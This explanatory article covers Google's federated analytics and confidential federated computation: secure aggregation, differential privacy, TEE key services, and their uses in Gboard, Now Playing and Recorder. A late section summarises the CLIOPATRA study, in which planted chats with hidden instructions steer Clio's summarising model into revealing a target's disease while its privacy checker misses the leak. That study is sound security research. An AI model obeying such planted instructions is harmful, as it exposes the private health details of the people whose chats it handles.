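# Daniel Ramage on Federated Analytics and Confidential Federated Computation

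## Federated analytics as proposed in 2020

Daniel Ramage is a research director at Google, where he has worked on federated learning and privacy technologies since 2011, according to Google Research's *Daniel Ramage* page. He and four co-authors introduced federated averaging, still among the most popular algorithms for federated learning, in a 2017 paper. He also helped to design secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets a server compute the sum of many devices' values without revealing any single value to it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), by Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, describes the protocol.

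Federated learning trains a shared model on data from many devices or organisations without giving the service provider their raw data in readable form. On phones, it runs in rounds. A server sends the current model to a few hundred phones, each phone adjusts it using its own data and sends back only the adjustment, and the server averages the adjustments into a new model. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues reported in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) that Google's system served about 10 million active devices a day. Federated analytics keeps this arrangement but computes statistics instead of training a model, and analysts see only the combined result from many devices.

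Ramage's work also repeatedly uses differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much one person's or device's data can change what an analyst releases. Engineers usually achieve it by capping each person's contribution and adding random noise. Leaving aside a small failure term, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. That factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

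A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature meant to keep a program's memory secret and its code unaltered, even from the machine's operator. Through remote attestation, the processor issues a signed report of which software the TEE is running, and a phone or an outside auditor can check that report before trusting the program with data. The 2020 proposal does not use TEEs, but Ramage's team later turned to them to address several of its gaps.

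### The proposal and its first uses

On 27 May 2020 Ramage and Stefano Mazzocchi, a Google software engineer, introduced federated analytics on Google's research blog. In *Federated Analytics* (2020), they defined it as "applying data science methods to the analysis of raw data" that stays on users' devices, with only aggregated results going to product engineers. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, a slightly earlier paper that Ramage co-wrote, had listed federated analytics under future work, as a way to monitor device statistics without logging raw data in the cloud.

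Federated analytics arose because engineers who train a keyboard model on phones have no real typing data in a data centre to test it against. They therefore reused the federated learning system, in Ramage and Mazzocchi's words, "without the learning part". A federated learning job can carry code that scores the model's predictions as well as code that trains it, and the scoring code can run alone. For Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, participating phones downloaded a candidate model, compared its next-word predictions with the words their owners had typed, and uploaded a score. This changed neither the model's weights nor the typing experience. Engineers averaged the scores to learn how the model performed across the population. The same method gave them basic facts such as the size of the datasets on the phones.

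Ramage's team soon used this approach for harder questions. In a 2019 paper on Google Research's list of his publications, he and his co-authors evaluated personalised versions of a keyboard model among tens of millions of users and found that a significant fraction of users benefited.

VentureBeat, covering the blog post on the day it appeared, called the technique "federated learning lite". The label fits the mathematics, since averages and counts are simpler than training, but analytics benefits more from large groups. For most models, updates from a few hundred phones per round are enough, and extra phones bring diminishing returns, whereas a popularity count keeps getting more precise as phones join.

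The main example in the 2020 post, Now Playing, does not involve evaluating models. This feature of Google's Pixel phones displays the name of whatever song is playing nearby. At the time, the phone matched the sound against a database of song fingerprints stored on the phone, and no audio left the device. (BGR's *Your Google Pixel's 'Now Playing' History Logs Every Song You've Heard* reports that the standalone app of 2026 can also look up unknown songs in the cloud.) Every phone in a region received the same database and could recognise only the songs in it. Google's engineers therefore wanted to know which songs in each regional database phones recognised most often, without learning what any particular phone had heard.

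Only phones whose owners had agreed to share usage and diagnostics data took part. When such a phone recognised a song, it added the track name to a history that the owner could read. Later, when the phone was idle, plugged in and on Wi-Fi, Google's server might include it in a round with several hundred others. The phone then computed recognition rates for the songs in its history, encrypted them using secure aggregation and sent them to the server. The server had no key to any single phone's message. It could decrypt only the total for each song, after combining the messages from the round.

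Engineers used these totals to revise the databases. Ramage and Mazzocchi report that the first revision raised overall song recognition by 5% across all Pixel phones worldwide. They give no starting rate and don't say whether 5% is a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. The figure is decent evidence that the totals were accurate enough to act on, but they don't compare federated analytics with any other way of choosing songs. A song missing from the database never enters any phone's history, so the totals can show which entries nobody needs but can't directly show which songs are missing. Google kept the method, and according to its help page, Now Playing uses federated analytics on the Pixel 4 and later phones.

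### How the server gets a total

The 2020 post explains secure aggregation with an example of three friends. Rakshita wants to know how many times Emily and Zheng have heard a song in total, but neither wants to reveal their own count. Suppose Emily has heard it 5 times and Zheng 3 times. They meet and agree on a random number, say 40, which they keep from Rakshita. Emily adds it to her count and reports 45. Zheng subtracts it from his and reports −37. Rakshita adds the two reports and gets the total, 8.

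She now knows the total but cannot recover the split. If Emily had heard the song once and Zheng 7 times, a mask of 44 would have produced the same two reports, and every other split of 8 also has a mask that would produce them. The real protocol also makes the numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. With a limit of 100, Zheng's −37 becomes 63, and 45 + 63 = 108 wraps round to 8.

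Hundreds of phones can do the same thing if every pair shares a mask, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. But in Google's system between 6% and 10% of devices dropped out on average, so a round of 500 would lose 30 to 50 of them, and each would leave behind masks with nothing to cancel them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) solved this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* by having each phone split its secrets into shares and distribute them among the others. If a phone drops out, the server can collect shares from enough of the remaining phones to reconstruct the missing masks and subtract them.

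That repair creates a new privacy risk. If a phone's message arrives late, or the operator falsely declares the phone lost, the server would hold both the message and the masks that hid it. So each phone adds a second, private mask and distributes shares of that too. For any one phone, the remaining phones will reveal shares of either the pairwise masks or the private mask, never both. Revealing the pairwise masks of a phone that really dropped out exposes nothing, because it sent no value, and revealing the private mask of a phone that finished leaves its value hidden by the pairwise masks.

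When Bonawitz and colleagues tested the 2017 version of the protocol with 500 clients and 100,000 values per client, the server needed about 2 seconds of computation if every client finished and about 62 seconds if a tenth dropped out. The server's work grows with the square of the number of phones, which in practice limited each group to hundreds of phones. For larger rounds, Google's 2019 system ran the protocol separately in each group and then added the group totals without it.

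For Now Playing, the server receives a count of how often the phones in a group recognised each song. The count can show that at least one phone heard a song, but not which one. The server can still identify which phones took part, because it invites them and relays the messages between them.

### What the design leaves open

Secure aggregation hides the individual inputs to a sum but doesn't limit what the sum reveals. Suppose 500 phones report 212 plays of a song, and a second run over the same data with one phone left out gives 209. The missing phone must have reported 3 plays. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) includes this subtraction among the attacks available to an operator who can choose whose data goes into each analysis. Differential privacy is designed to limit this kind of inference. Ramage and Mazzocchi mention adding small random values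 to the counts to strengthen the protection, but for Now Playing they describe only summing over hundreds of devices.

The operator can also mount a Sybil attack, which surrounds one real person's data with fake participants so that the total reveals that person's contribution. Suppose a round requires 500 phones. The operator fills 499 places with software that follows the protocol and reports zero for every song, then invites one real phone whose owner has heard a certain song 5 times. The masks cancel, and the total is 5 + 0 + 0 + … = 5. The attack doesn't break any cryptography, and the real phone can't tell that the other 499 participants are fake.

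Ramage and his co-authors knew about this weakness from the start. In 2016 they accepted that phones could not authenticate one another, but argued that the protocol was still useful because it held against anything short of an actively malicious server. The 2017 paper includes a version proven secure against a malicious server, but it requires a public registry where phones record their identities, so that the server cannot simulate as many clients as it likes. The operator can still simulate clients if it can enrol phones of its own. In 2024 Eichner and colleagues wrote that secure aggregation offers no protection against Sybil attacks, and Daly, Eichner and colleagues called scalable defences an open problem in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), which Ramage also co-wrote.

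Each phone can add enough noise to protect its owner before anything leaves the device, which works even if every other phone in the round is fake. But this makes the total less accurate. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of phones, so if 500 phones each add the full amount, the total has about 22 times as much noise as it would if a trusted server had added that amount once at the end. In distributed DP, each phone instead adds about 1/22 of the full amount, so that the total has the right amount of noise. But in the Sybil example, the 499 fake phones add no noise, which leaves the one real phone with 1/22 of the intended protection.

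Google deployed distributed DP for an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. In *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, Hartmann and Kairouz (2023) acknowledged that a malicious server could inject fake clients. They also put ε "in the hundreds", where the formal guarantee means very little. Their tests still showed that the noise cut the model's memorisation of training data by more than half, so it gave some protection that ε didn't reflect.

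Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues at Meta (2024) raised practical complaints as well, writing in *Federated Analytics in Practice* that compromised accuracy, inflexibility and poor scaling limited existing federated analytics systems. They were presenting their own system, so they had an incentive to stress these faults, but Google's own cryptographers concede part of the point. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that secure aggregation never came into widespread use because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages.

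If the server adds the noise, the result is accurate, and properly calibrated noise protects each real person no matter how many of the others are fake. But that protection depends on the server's software doing what the operator promises, and users had no way to check. In March 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage still wrote in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* that users of traditional federated analytics "cannot inspect how their data is being aggregated". The phone's software was only partly open source. Now Playing belongs to a proprietary Android package, although by 2022 its traffic to outside servers went through open-source code (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, *Private Compute Core Architecture*, 2022).

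The 2016 paper hinted at a remedy, suggesting that the small piece of code handling the key exchange could run on a trusted platform with remote attestation. The 2024 design goes much further, using a TEE-hosted key service that releases decryption keys only to programs the device has approved.

### The 2020 design against its authors' principles

Daly and colleagues list four privacy principles, which they credit to a 2021 article by Kallista Bonawitz, Peter Kairouz, Brendan McMahan and Ramage. They assess how far federated learning practice met each principle from 2017 to 2020, and intend the discussion to cover analytics too.

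Federated analytics did best on data minimisation, the principle that every party should see as little as possible. Raw data stayed on the phone, and the server combined the reports immediately. Daly and colleagues date cryptographic aggregation to 2021–2024, but Now Playing was using secure aggregation by May 2020. Federated analytics did moderately well on transparency and control. Pixel owners could read their own song history and decline to share diagnostics, but Daly and colleagues treat finer choices about individual computations as a goal for 2025 and later.

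Anonymisation means that a released result reveals nothing unique to one person. Daly and colleagues record no formal guarantee of it for 2017–2020. Model training gained formal guarantees fairly quickly, and Google went on to launch more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. Those guarantees hold only if the server adds the noise as claimed, so they depend on verifiability, the principle that users and outside auditors can check privacy claims. The 2020 design met this principle least. People could read whatever code Google had published, but it was difficult to confirm that a device was running it, and they had no comparable way to check the server. Daly and colleagues list verifiability for 2021–2024 as "Same as FL 2017-2020".

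## How encrypted uploads are tied to approved computations

Confidential federated computation lets phones upload encrypted data that only pre-approved programs in TEEs can decrypt. Ramage and Hubert Eichner, a colleague at Google, conceived and coordinated the design, which Eichner and colleagues published in April 2024 and revised in March 2025. A key service holds the decryption keys. It is called the "ledger" in the 2024 paper and the "key management service" in later ones. Before uploading, a phone binds its data to an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data, how often they may do so and under what privacy limits.

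### What the operator can do

Eichner and colleagues assume that the server operator may be an attacker who can start, stop and copy programs at will, control the operating system and network around each TEE, and read, alter, delete or restore any stored file. The operator also chooses which uploads go into which analysis and can invent uploads from phones that don't exist. Data scientists may write queries meant to single out one person, and one attacker may hold several of these roles at once.

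The design can't stop a careless or malicious author from writing a weak access policy. But users and auditors can read the policy, and nobody can change it for data that phones have already uploaded.

The defence against all of this depends on the TEE working as intended. The 2024 threat model excludes physical attacks on the processor, flaws in it, and side channels such as timing and memory use. Eichner and colleagues argue that an attack would require both a break in the chip maker's guarantees and someone on the platform to exploit it. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) state the underlying assumption that the chip maker and the company running the analytics are independent and don't collude.

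### One upload from phone to result

When a phone connects, the server offers it a set of tasks and the conditions for joining each one. The phone checks whether it qualifies, partly by using its own log of past contributions, for example to limit itself to one upload per day. It then runs the task's query on its local database and keeps only the selected data.

The server also sends the access policy, the key service's attestation report and a public key. The phone checks that the report traces back to a genuine processor, that the firmware, operating system and key service are approved versions, and that this key service generated the public key. It also checks that the policy is approved, using either a built-in list or a signature recorded in a public transparency log. If any check fails, the phone doesn't upload.

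If they all pass, the phone encrypts its data with a single-use key. It then encrypts, or "wraps", that key with the key service's public key. The wrapping also covers the access policy, which stays readable but must match exactly when the key service unwraps the key. If an operator substitutes a laxer policy, the unwrapping fails. The phone sends the encrypted data and the wrapped key to ordinary storage, and can then go offline.

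Hours or days later, the operator starts the first processing program in another TEE. The program generates a key pair, and its attestation covers the public key, the program's code and its privacy settings. A helper program outside the TEE passes this attestation and the wrapped key to the key service, which compares the code and settings with the policy. In the 2024 design, the key service also checks whether the policy still permits a use of this upload, and records the new use. If all checks pass, it unwraps the key and returns it over a channel that only the attested program can read. The key service never handles the uploaded data, so larger uploads don't add to its work.

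The processing program decrypts the data, does its step and encrypts the output under a new key. It again wraps this key for the key service and binds it to the policy, so the next program has to make its own request. Between steps, the operator stores and moves only encrypted files. A dishonest operator can delay or stop the work, but only the last program may write a result that people can read, and only after adding noise.

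*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a chain in which devices verify the key service, and the key service verifies the approved processing steps. The phone can rely on this chain because it has confirmed that the key service runs code that releases keys only to programs named in the policy. The phone never checks those programs itself, and usually couldn't, because they may not be running yet when it uploads. Cheu and colleagues add that sending each phone one attestation instead of many also saves bandwidth. An untrusted file server can deliver the signed report and public key, so the phone doesn't need to contact the key service.

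This arrangement depends heavily on one program, the key service. A bug that made it release keys too freely would put every upload encrypted under those keys at risk, even if engineers had written the processing programs carefully.

### A policy with two steps

In an example access policy from Eichner and colleagues, a SELECT step picks the relevant fields from each upload, and a DP sum then adds them across phones with ε ≤ 1 and δ ≤ 10^-15. The SELECT program may read each upload once, the sum program may read each SELECT output once, and no other program may read either.

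The symbol δ (delta) stands for the small failure term that accompanies ε. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's contributions, and any set S of possible results. A program M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

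and if the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The factor e^ε is the limit introduced earlier, and δ is a small allowance on top of it.

The δ term matters for rare items. Suppose Alice is the only person whose upload mentions green eggs. If her data were different, "green eggs" could not appear in the results, so its probability would be 0, and e^ε × 0 is still 0. Without δ, the program could never publish a list of items that it had discovered in people's uploads. The DP sum adds noise to every total and drops any row whose noisy total falls below a threshold. The threshold is high enough that noise will almost never push a lone person's item over it, and δ limits that risk, to one in a quadrillion when δ is 10^-15.

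The amount of noise depends on how much one phone can change the totals, so the program first limits each phone's contribution. In the paper's example, a phone lists red apples twice, with weights of 3 and 1. The program merges the two rows into one with a weight of 4, then reduces that weight to the maximum of 3. It also keeps at most two kinds of item per phone, chosen at random. One phone can therefore add at most 2 × 3 = 6 to the weights. The noise grows in proportion to that figure and doubles when ε is halved.

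The key service does not release keys to a program whose settings are looser than the policy allows. Elsewhere in the paper, Eichner and colleagues give a sample query with ε = 1 and δ = 10^-8. This policy would not allow that query, because its δ is ten million times the limit.

The SELECT step needs no ε of its own. A DP guarantee holds whatever each person's data contains, so a program can first transform one person's data in any way without weakening the guarantee. Eichner and colleagues use this property to let companies keep the per-person step secret. The open-source program around the secret code must pass in one person's data at a time and clear the code's memory between people. Otherwise, code with access to 500 people's uploads could return 500 outputs that all describe Alice, and the DP sum would count her as 500 people.

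### Why the service must remember past use

Even the right amount of noise won't protect privacy if the operator can rerun the analysis. Suppose the true total is 1,000 and the noise typically shifts the published figure by about 10. If the operator runs the analysis 100 times with fresh noise and averages the answers, the random errors largely cancel, and the typical error falls by a factor of √100 = 10, to about 1. Privacy losses also add up. By the simplest accounting, 100 results at ε = 1 have a combined guarantee of ε = 100, which is too weak to be useful.

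Reusing the same noise every time would stop the averaging, but Eichner and colleagues point out that the subtraction attack would still work. If the operator runs the analysis with and without Alice's upload, the identical noise cancels and the difference is exactly her contribution. Fresh noise would blur the difference, but the operator could repeat the pair of runs and average the differences.

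Limiting how many times each upload can be used blocks both attacks. If each upload may enter only one analysis, the first run uses up that permission for everyone included. The operator can't obtain the keys to those uploads again, so it can't compute a second total to average with the first or subtract from it.

The operator might instead copy Alice's encrypted upload 500 times and submit the copies as if they came from 500 people. Her contribution of 3 would become 1,500, but the noise would still be only large enough to hide one copy. To prevent this, the key service tracks the use of each upload. It also puts a unique number on every permission it issues, so a processing program can reject a permission that someone replays to make it process the same data twice.

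Use limits don't stop a Sybil attack, because the fake uploads are all new. The key service can't distinguish them from real ones, as Cheu and colleagues acknowledge, so the protection comes from DP. In the earlier round, where 499 fake phones report zero and one real phone reports 5 plays of a song, the operator now gets 5 plus noise instead of 5. If the program caps each phone at 5 plays of that one song and uses standard Laplace noise at ε = 1, the noise averages 5 in size. The final program adds all of the noise, whereas in distributed DP the fake phones could leave out their share.

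The same reasoning applies to any other calculation that influences the result. Cheu and colleagues' system sets contribution limits automatically, for instance by estimating the 83rd percentile of how many groups each upload touches. They show that if the system calculated this percentile exactly, the operator could learn whether Alice belongs to a second, embarrassing group. The operator would mix her upload with 82 fake ones that each belong to one group and 17 that each belong to two. Sorted by number of groups, Alice's upload would always be 83rd, so the percentile would be 2 if she belongs to the second group and 1 if she doesn't. The system therefore estimates the percentile with DP, using a separate random portion of the uploads so that no upload loses privacy in both calculations.

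However, a one-use limit applies to each upload, not each person. In the 2025 system, each upload counts as a separate privacy unit, so someone who uploads every week incurs the stated ε every week. The phone has to keep to that schedule, using its own log of past contributions.

### Keeping the record safe

All of these limits fail if the operator can erase the record of past use. Encrypting the record before saving it to disk prevents the operator from reading or forging it, but the operator could still restore a copy saved before an analysis ran and run the analysis again. This is called a rollback attack. In a forking attack, the operator starts two copies of the key service from the same saved state, and each copy grants a use that should be allowed only once. Some processors have hardware counters that can expose an outdated file, but Eichner and colleagues rejected that approach because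 it is slow, provides weak security and quickly exhausts the counters.

The system instead keeps the record in the TEE's memory, alongside the private keys. If an operator restarts the key service to erase the record and expose the uploads, the restart also erases the keys, which makes the uploads permanently unreadable.

Van Overveldt and Ramage note that if the key service ran in a single TEE, even an ordinary crash would lose every dataset and intermediate result it protected. Google therefore runs it as a group of TEEs with matching copies of the keys and records, kept consistent by Raft, a widely used protocol for replicated databases. In Raft, one machine acts as leader and sends each change to the others, and the change takes effect only when a majority have stored it. A group of five can lose two members and keep working. If the operator splits the group in two, only one side can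 have a majority, so the two sides can't both approve a use that is allowed only once.

Standard Raft assumes that machines may crash but otherwise follow the protocol, which isn't a safe assumption when the operator may be hostile. Eichner and colleagues use a hardened version and rely on the TEEs to keep each copy running the expected code with its memory intact. The replication protects only against the loss of some machines, so if the whole group restarts, the keys and records are lost together.

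The 2024 key service counted the uses of every upload, so its records grew with the amount of data. According to Google Parfait's *Confidential Federated Compute*, a page in the company's public code collection, this became a bottleneck for large analyses. The engineers replaced the service with a version that leaves the counting to each pipeline, the sequence of programs that carries out an analysis. A pipeline often needs only a very short record, such as "all data before 2025-01-01 has no remaining budget", an example from Cheu and colleagues. The key service still stores the record and protects it against rollback, but the pipeline's code determines what the record means. To confirm a use limit, an auditor must therefore read that code as well as the key service's.

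### Releasing results and updating the record together

The later design controls when results are released. It doesn't need to prevent every repeated run, because an encrypted output is of little use to the operator. A pipeline can require its stored record to change before anyone receives a readable result. Suppose the operator starts two runs of a one-use analysis from the same record. Both can compute a noised total, but the first to finish updates the record and releases its answer. The key service then rejects the other run's update because it is based on an outdated version of the record, so that run's total stays encrypted.

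*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to model training, where a single job can release many results over several weeks. A main TEE, the "root", runs a Python program and hands out work to other TEEs after checking their attestations, which extends the chain of checks that starts at the phone. Before uploading, the phone approves an access policy that contains the full text of that program and the digital fingerprints of the software that runs it. In the paper's sample policy, the program includes a line that stops it with an error if its privacy loss exceeds 0.58 on the zCDP scale, a measure used for model training.

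Long jobs sometimes crash, and restarting one carelessly could have the same effect as deliberately repeating it. Daly and colleagues describe a job of 1,000 training rounds that releases a noised model every 10 rounds and saves encrypted recovery information after each one. The root TEE fails partway through round 206. By then it has released the model from round 200 and, in the same operation, updated the key service's record to identify the recovery information saved at that point.

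A replacement TEE may resume from the information saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. If it starts from round 200, it repeats five rounds, but nobody outside the TEEs has seen a model from those rounds. It is not allowed to start from round 199 or earlier, because it would then run round 200 again with fresh noise and release a second version of that model. The operator could learn more about the training data by comparing the two versions than from either one alone.

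## What the system has been used for and what it measured

Google has reported three uses of confidential federated computation: finding new words for Gboard, sorting voice recordings by topic, and training Gboard's language models. Ramage co-wrote the account of each.

### New words for Gboard

Gboard's models run on the phone, which limits their vocabulary to a couple of hundred thousand words per language. The keyboard can't suggest a word missing from that vocabulary, and may "correct" it even when the user typed it properly. So Google wants to know which missing words many people type. But the missing words typed on a phone can also include addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers.

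Other Google researchers had worked on this problem for years. In *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words*, Chen, Mathews and colleagues (2019) had phones train a small neural network to predict the next character of words outside the dictionary. Engineers then had the trained network generate words letter by letter, expecting it to produce common words most often. In a simulation on public Reddit comments, about 91% of the 100,000 most frequently generated words occurred in the data. On real phones, the method found names then in the news, such as "kavanaugh" and "khabib". It could also generate words that nobody had typed, and engineers couldn't check for these because the real words stayed on the phones. The experiment didn't use DP, so there was no formal guarantee against the network memorising a rare private string.

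Counting words directly avoids invented ones. *Federated Heavy Hitters Discovery with Differential Privacy* (2019) introduced TrieHH, a method that builds common words as a tree of prefixes. Google later used a variant, LDP-TrieHH, that adds noise on each phone before any data leaves it. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues explain the variant in *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (2024), using the word "COVID-19" as an example. Once "COV" is on the server's list of common beginnings, the server sends the list to a new group of phones, and a phone whose owner typed "COVID-19" reports only "COVI". The server keeps the 10,000 or so most popular extensions and sends them to the next group.

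The phone also disguises its answer. With 10,000 beginnings and 100 possible next characters, there are a million candidates. By the paper's formulas, at ε = 10, the setting Google used, the phone sends 46 candidates for each word. These include the true one about half the time, and the phone picks the rest at random. Across 500,000 phones, the random picks spread out evenly, so the common extensions stand out. But someone who read a single reply would have about a 50% chance of having correctly narrowed a million candidates to 46.

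Google ran LDP-TrieHH on 15 million phones set to US English, and each phone could report up to 60 words from 60 days. The discovered words, among them "dragonborn" and "srry", covered 16.8% of the out-of-vocabulary words that a test group typed. In earlier trials, where the targets were rare words already in the dictionary, coverage ranged from 77% to 92%. Van Overveldt and Ramage write that LDP-TrieHH took weeks to run and often failed to find new words in languages with few users.

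Their replacement, announced in March 2025, doesn't use a tree or add noise on the phone. Each phone encrypts its unknown words and uploads them. One program inside a TEE limits how many words each phone can contribute and adds up partial counts. Another combines the counts, adds noise, and releases only the words whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. In two days, this method found 3,600 Indonesian words missing from Gboard. Van Overveldt and Ramage don't say how much typing those words account for, or how many words LDP-TrieHH would have found in Indonesian, so the figure can't be compared with the 16.8%.

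The privacy comparison needs some care, because the published values of ε protect different things.

| Method | ε | What it protects | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDP-TrieHH, noise added on the phone | 10 | One word, about one per day | The phone's software works |
| LDP-TrieHH, after the server combines replies | 0.315 | One word, about one per day | The server never looks at single replies |
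| Histogram in TEEs | ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | One device's contribution for a week | The TEEs and approved programs work |

Van Overveldt and Ramage compare ε = 10 per device per day with ε = ln 3 per device per week, which bound the probability ratio at about 22,000 and 3. Ignoring the small δ term, a bound of 3 means that an observer who gave even odds on whether someone's words were in the data could become at most 75% sure. The same observer could become nearly certain under a bound of 22,000. The gap is wider when both are measured per week, because by the simplest accounting seven days at ε = 10 add up to ε = 70.

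However, the older guarantee holds even if the operator reads every reply, whereas the newer one depends on the TEEs. Someone who broke into a TEE would find the words themselves, without any noise. If users were willing to trust the server, LDP-TrieHH already offered 0.315 per word. The new system improves the guarantee for people who don't trust Google but do trust the processor.

### Topics in Recorder transcripts

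Recorder is an app for Google's Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. Its developers wanted to know whether people were recording business meetings, reminders or notes to themselves, which they couldn't learn by counting button presses. In October 2025 Lagzdin and Ramage described a system that has a language model read the transcripts inside a TEE. They call the results "provably private insights".

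Only users who turn on the "Improve for everyone" setting take part, and only a subset of their transcripts goes to Google, in encrypted form. Gemma 3 4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, assigns each transcript to a topic. The program then counts the topics, adds noise and releases the totals. In the 2026 conference talk *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon gives the example of a voice note containing names, phone numbers and an insurance policy number, from which only the label "Reminder" is passed on to be counted.

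Developers can change the question put to Gemma as often as they like. Suppose one tries to single out a person by having Gemma label a transcript "yes" if it mentions a particular insurance claim. Gemma may label it correctly, and the true count for "yes" may be exactly 1. But the noise depends on how much one upload can change the totals, whatever the question. At ε = 1, a developer who started with even odds that the transcript was in the batch could become at most about 73% sure, again leaving aside δ. Lagzdin and Ramage write that the statistics "would not reveal it", which is slightly stronger than what DP promises. The one-use limit on uploads stops the developer from asking repeatedly about the same upload. Cheu and colleagues also isolate each run of Gemma in the same way as the secret per-person code described earlier.

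The guarantee also depends on whether it protects a user or a single upload. Lagzdin and Ramage, and also Tandon, describe the ε = 1 guarantee as "user-level", but Cheu and colleagues state that it protects one upload. The two are the same only if each user uploads once. Someone who makes ten uploads about the same unusual subject adds 10 to its count, but the noise is only large enough to hide 1. By simple addition, their guarantee is ε = 10. Google planned to fix this by putting a temporary identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload, so that the program could gather one person's uploads for a week and limit them together.

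Analysts have to limit how many groups each upload can count towards, and they have to do so without seeing the data. If the limit is too low, the program discards real information, and if it is too high, the program adds more noise than it needs. The system can set the limit itself, using the private estimate of the 83rd percentile described earlier. Cheu and colleagues chose the size of the random sample so that the estimate has a 90% chance of falling between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles. With an exact estimate, roughly one upload in six would exceed the limit and lose some of its data.

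Lagzdin and Ramage publish a chart of the resulting topics, but they don't report how often Gemma chose the right one. DP doesn't check the labels, so wrong labels would still make the counts wrong. They suggest that a model in the TEE could also grade the summaries Recorder produces, but the accuracy of its grades would need checking too. Speed is another limit. Tandon reports batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs, all on ordinary processors, and says that models above 20 billion parameters remain a significant challenge.

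### Systems that rely on a model to remove private details

Other companies study AI use by having language models strip out personal information before anyone reads the results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of one such system, Anthropic's Clio. One model summarises each chat and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries and discards small groups. A second model describes each remaining group, and another checks the descriptions for private information.

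The attacker in the study knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the target discussed with a chatbot. If Clio requires at least 50 chats per group, the attacker submits 49 that mention the known details. Clio tends to put these in the same group as the target's chat, which brings the group up to the minimum size. The attacker's chats also contain hidden instructions telling the second model to include the disease in its description.

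Annamalai and colleagues tested this attack on 100 synthetic medical chats, mixed with 1,000 real chats on other subjects. In one version, the attacker guesses only after finding a matching description. When Clio ran on Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65% of targets, and about 98% of those guesses were correct. With Claude models, for which Anthropic designed the prompts, the attacker named a disease for 17% of targets and was always right. Someone guessing from the known details alone would have been right for 22% of all targets, but would have had no way to tell which guesses were correct. The attack succeeded less often with more data. When Clio ran on the Claude models with 100,000 chats, even an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease for only 2% of targets.

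Across four families of models, Clio's built-in privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them its top privacy rating. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. The company later reported that outside testers had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that those tests didn't adequately cover outsiders who plant chats.

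Peter Kairouz, one of the three authors, works at Google and also co-wrote the Recorder paper, so he has a stake in the comparison. But the team also considers Google's own ATLAS system, which likewise begins by redacting personal details, vulnerable, though they didn't attack it.

CLIOPATRA succeeds because one model reads the target's chat alongside the attacker's. In the Recorder system, the model reads one upload at a time, so planted instructions can change only the label of the upload that contains them. An attacker could still plant uploads that all carry a guessed label and watch whether the target's upload raises the count, but the noise is meant to hide that difference. Annamalai and colleagues didn't test the Recorder system, but they tested Urania, a DP system similar to Clio. The share of correct guesses fell from 100% to between 15% and 51% at ε = 25, depending on the model.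 At ε = 50, it was between 58% and 100%. So DP helps, but only if ε is small enough, and Urania also covered fewer topics than Clio. The Recorder system uses a much smaller ε, but it releases only counts, while Clio releases written descriptions.

### Training Gboard's language models

In September 2026 the team reported moving Gboard's model training into TEEs. Each phone now uploads encrypted training data once instead of computing changes to the model, and the training happens on Google's servers.

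The new system let far more phones contribute. Daly and colleagues compare two runs for a Japanese model, each with 3,000 rounds and 6,500 contributions per round. Over 38 days, the old system had 35.5 million devices available but used data from only 8.5 million. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it, for example because their owners unplugged them. The old system also favored phones that were often available, or available when few others were. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally. Preparing an upload is quick, so phones rarely failed partway through.

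Having all the data before training starts also reduces the noise needed. A device that contributes to many rounds leaves more of a trace in the model, so the algorithm has to add more noise to hide it. The algorithm also makes the noise in different rounds partly cancel, which improves accuracy but gives less protection to a device whose contributions are close together. The old system couldn't plan when each phone would contribute. It made phones wait six days between contributions, but the timing otherwise depended on when people charged them. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, one device could have contributed 8 times, at intervals as short as 561 rounds.

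In the new system, the program can work through all the uploads before reusing any. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 per round, one pass takes about 1,820 rounds, so 5,000 rounds use each upload at most three times. For the same privacy limit (a zCDP of 0.232), the required noise multiplier, which measures noise relative to the largest effect one contribution can have, fell from 9.54 to 5.16. This reduction comes from the schedule, and the TEEs contribute indirectly by allowing Google to hold the data in advance without being able to read it.

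Daly and colleagues then tested English models in live use, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The best model from the new system had a zCDP of 0.215, against 0.641 for the model already in production, and took three weeks to train instead of two months. Typing speed and the rate at which users changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same. On the ε scale the improvement looks smaller. A standard conversion is

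ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

where ρ is the zCDP value. At δ = 10^-10 it gives about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one, so a threefold cut in zCDP is less than a twofold cut in ε. The test is good evidence that Google can now get the same typing quality with more privacy and in less time. It doesn't show that people type any better.

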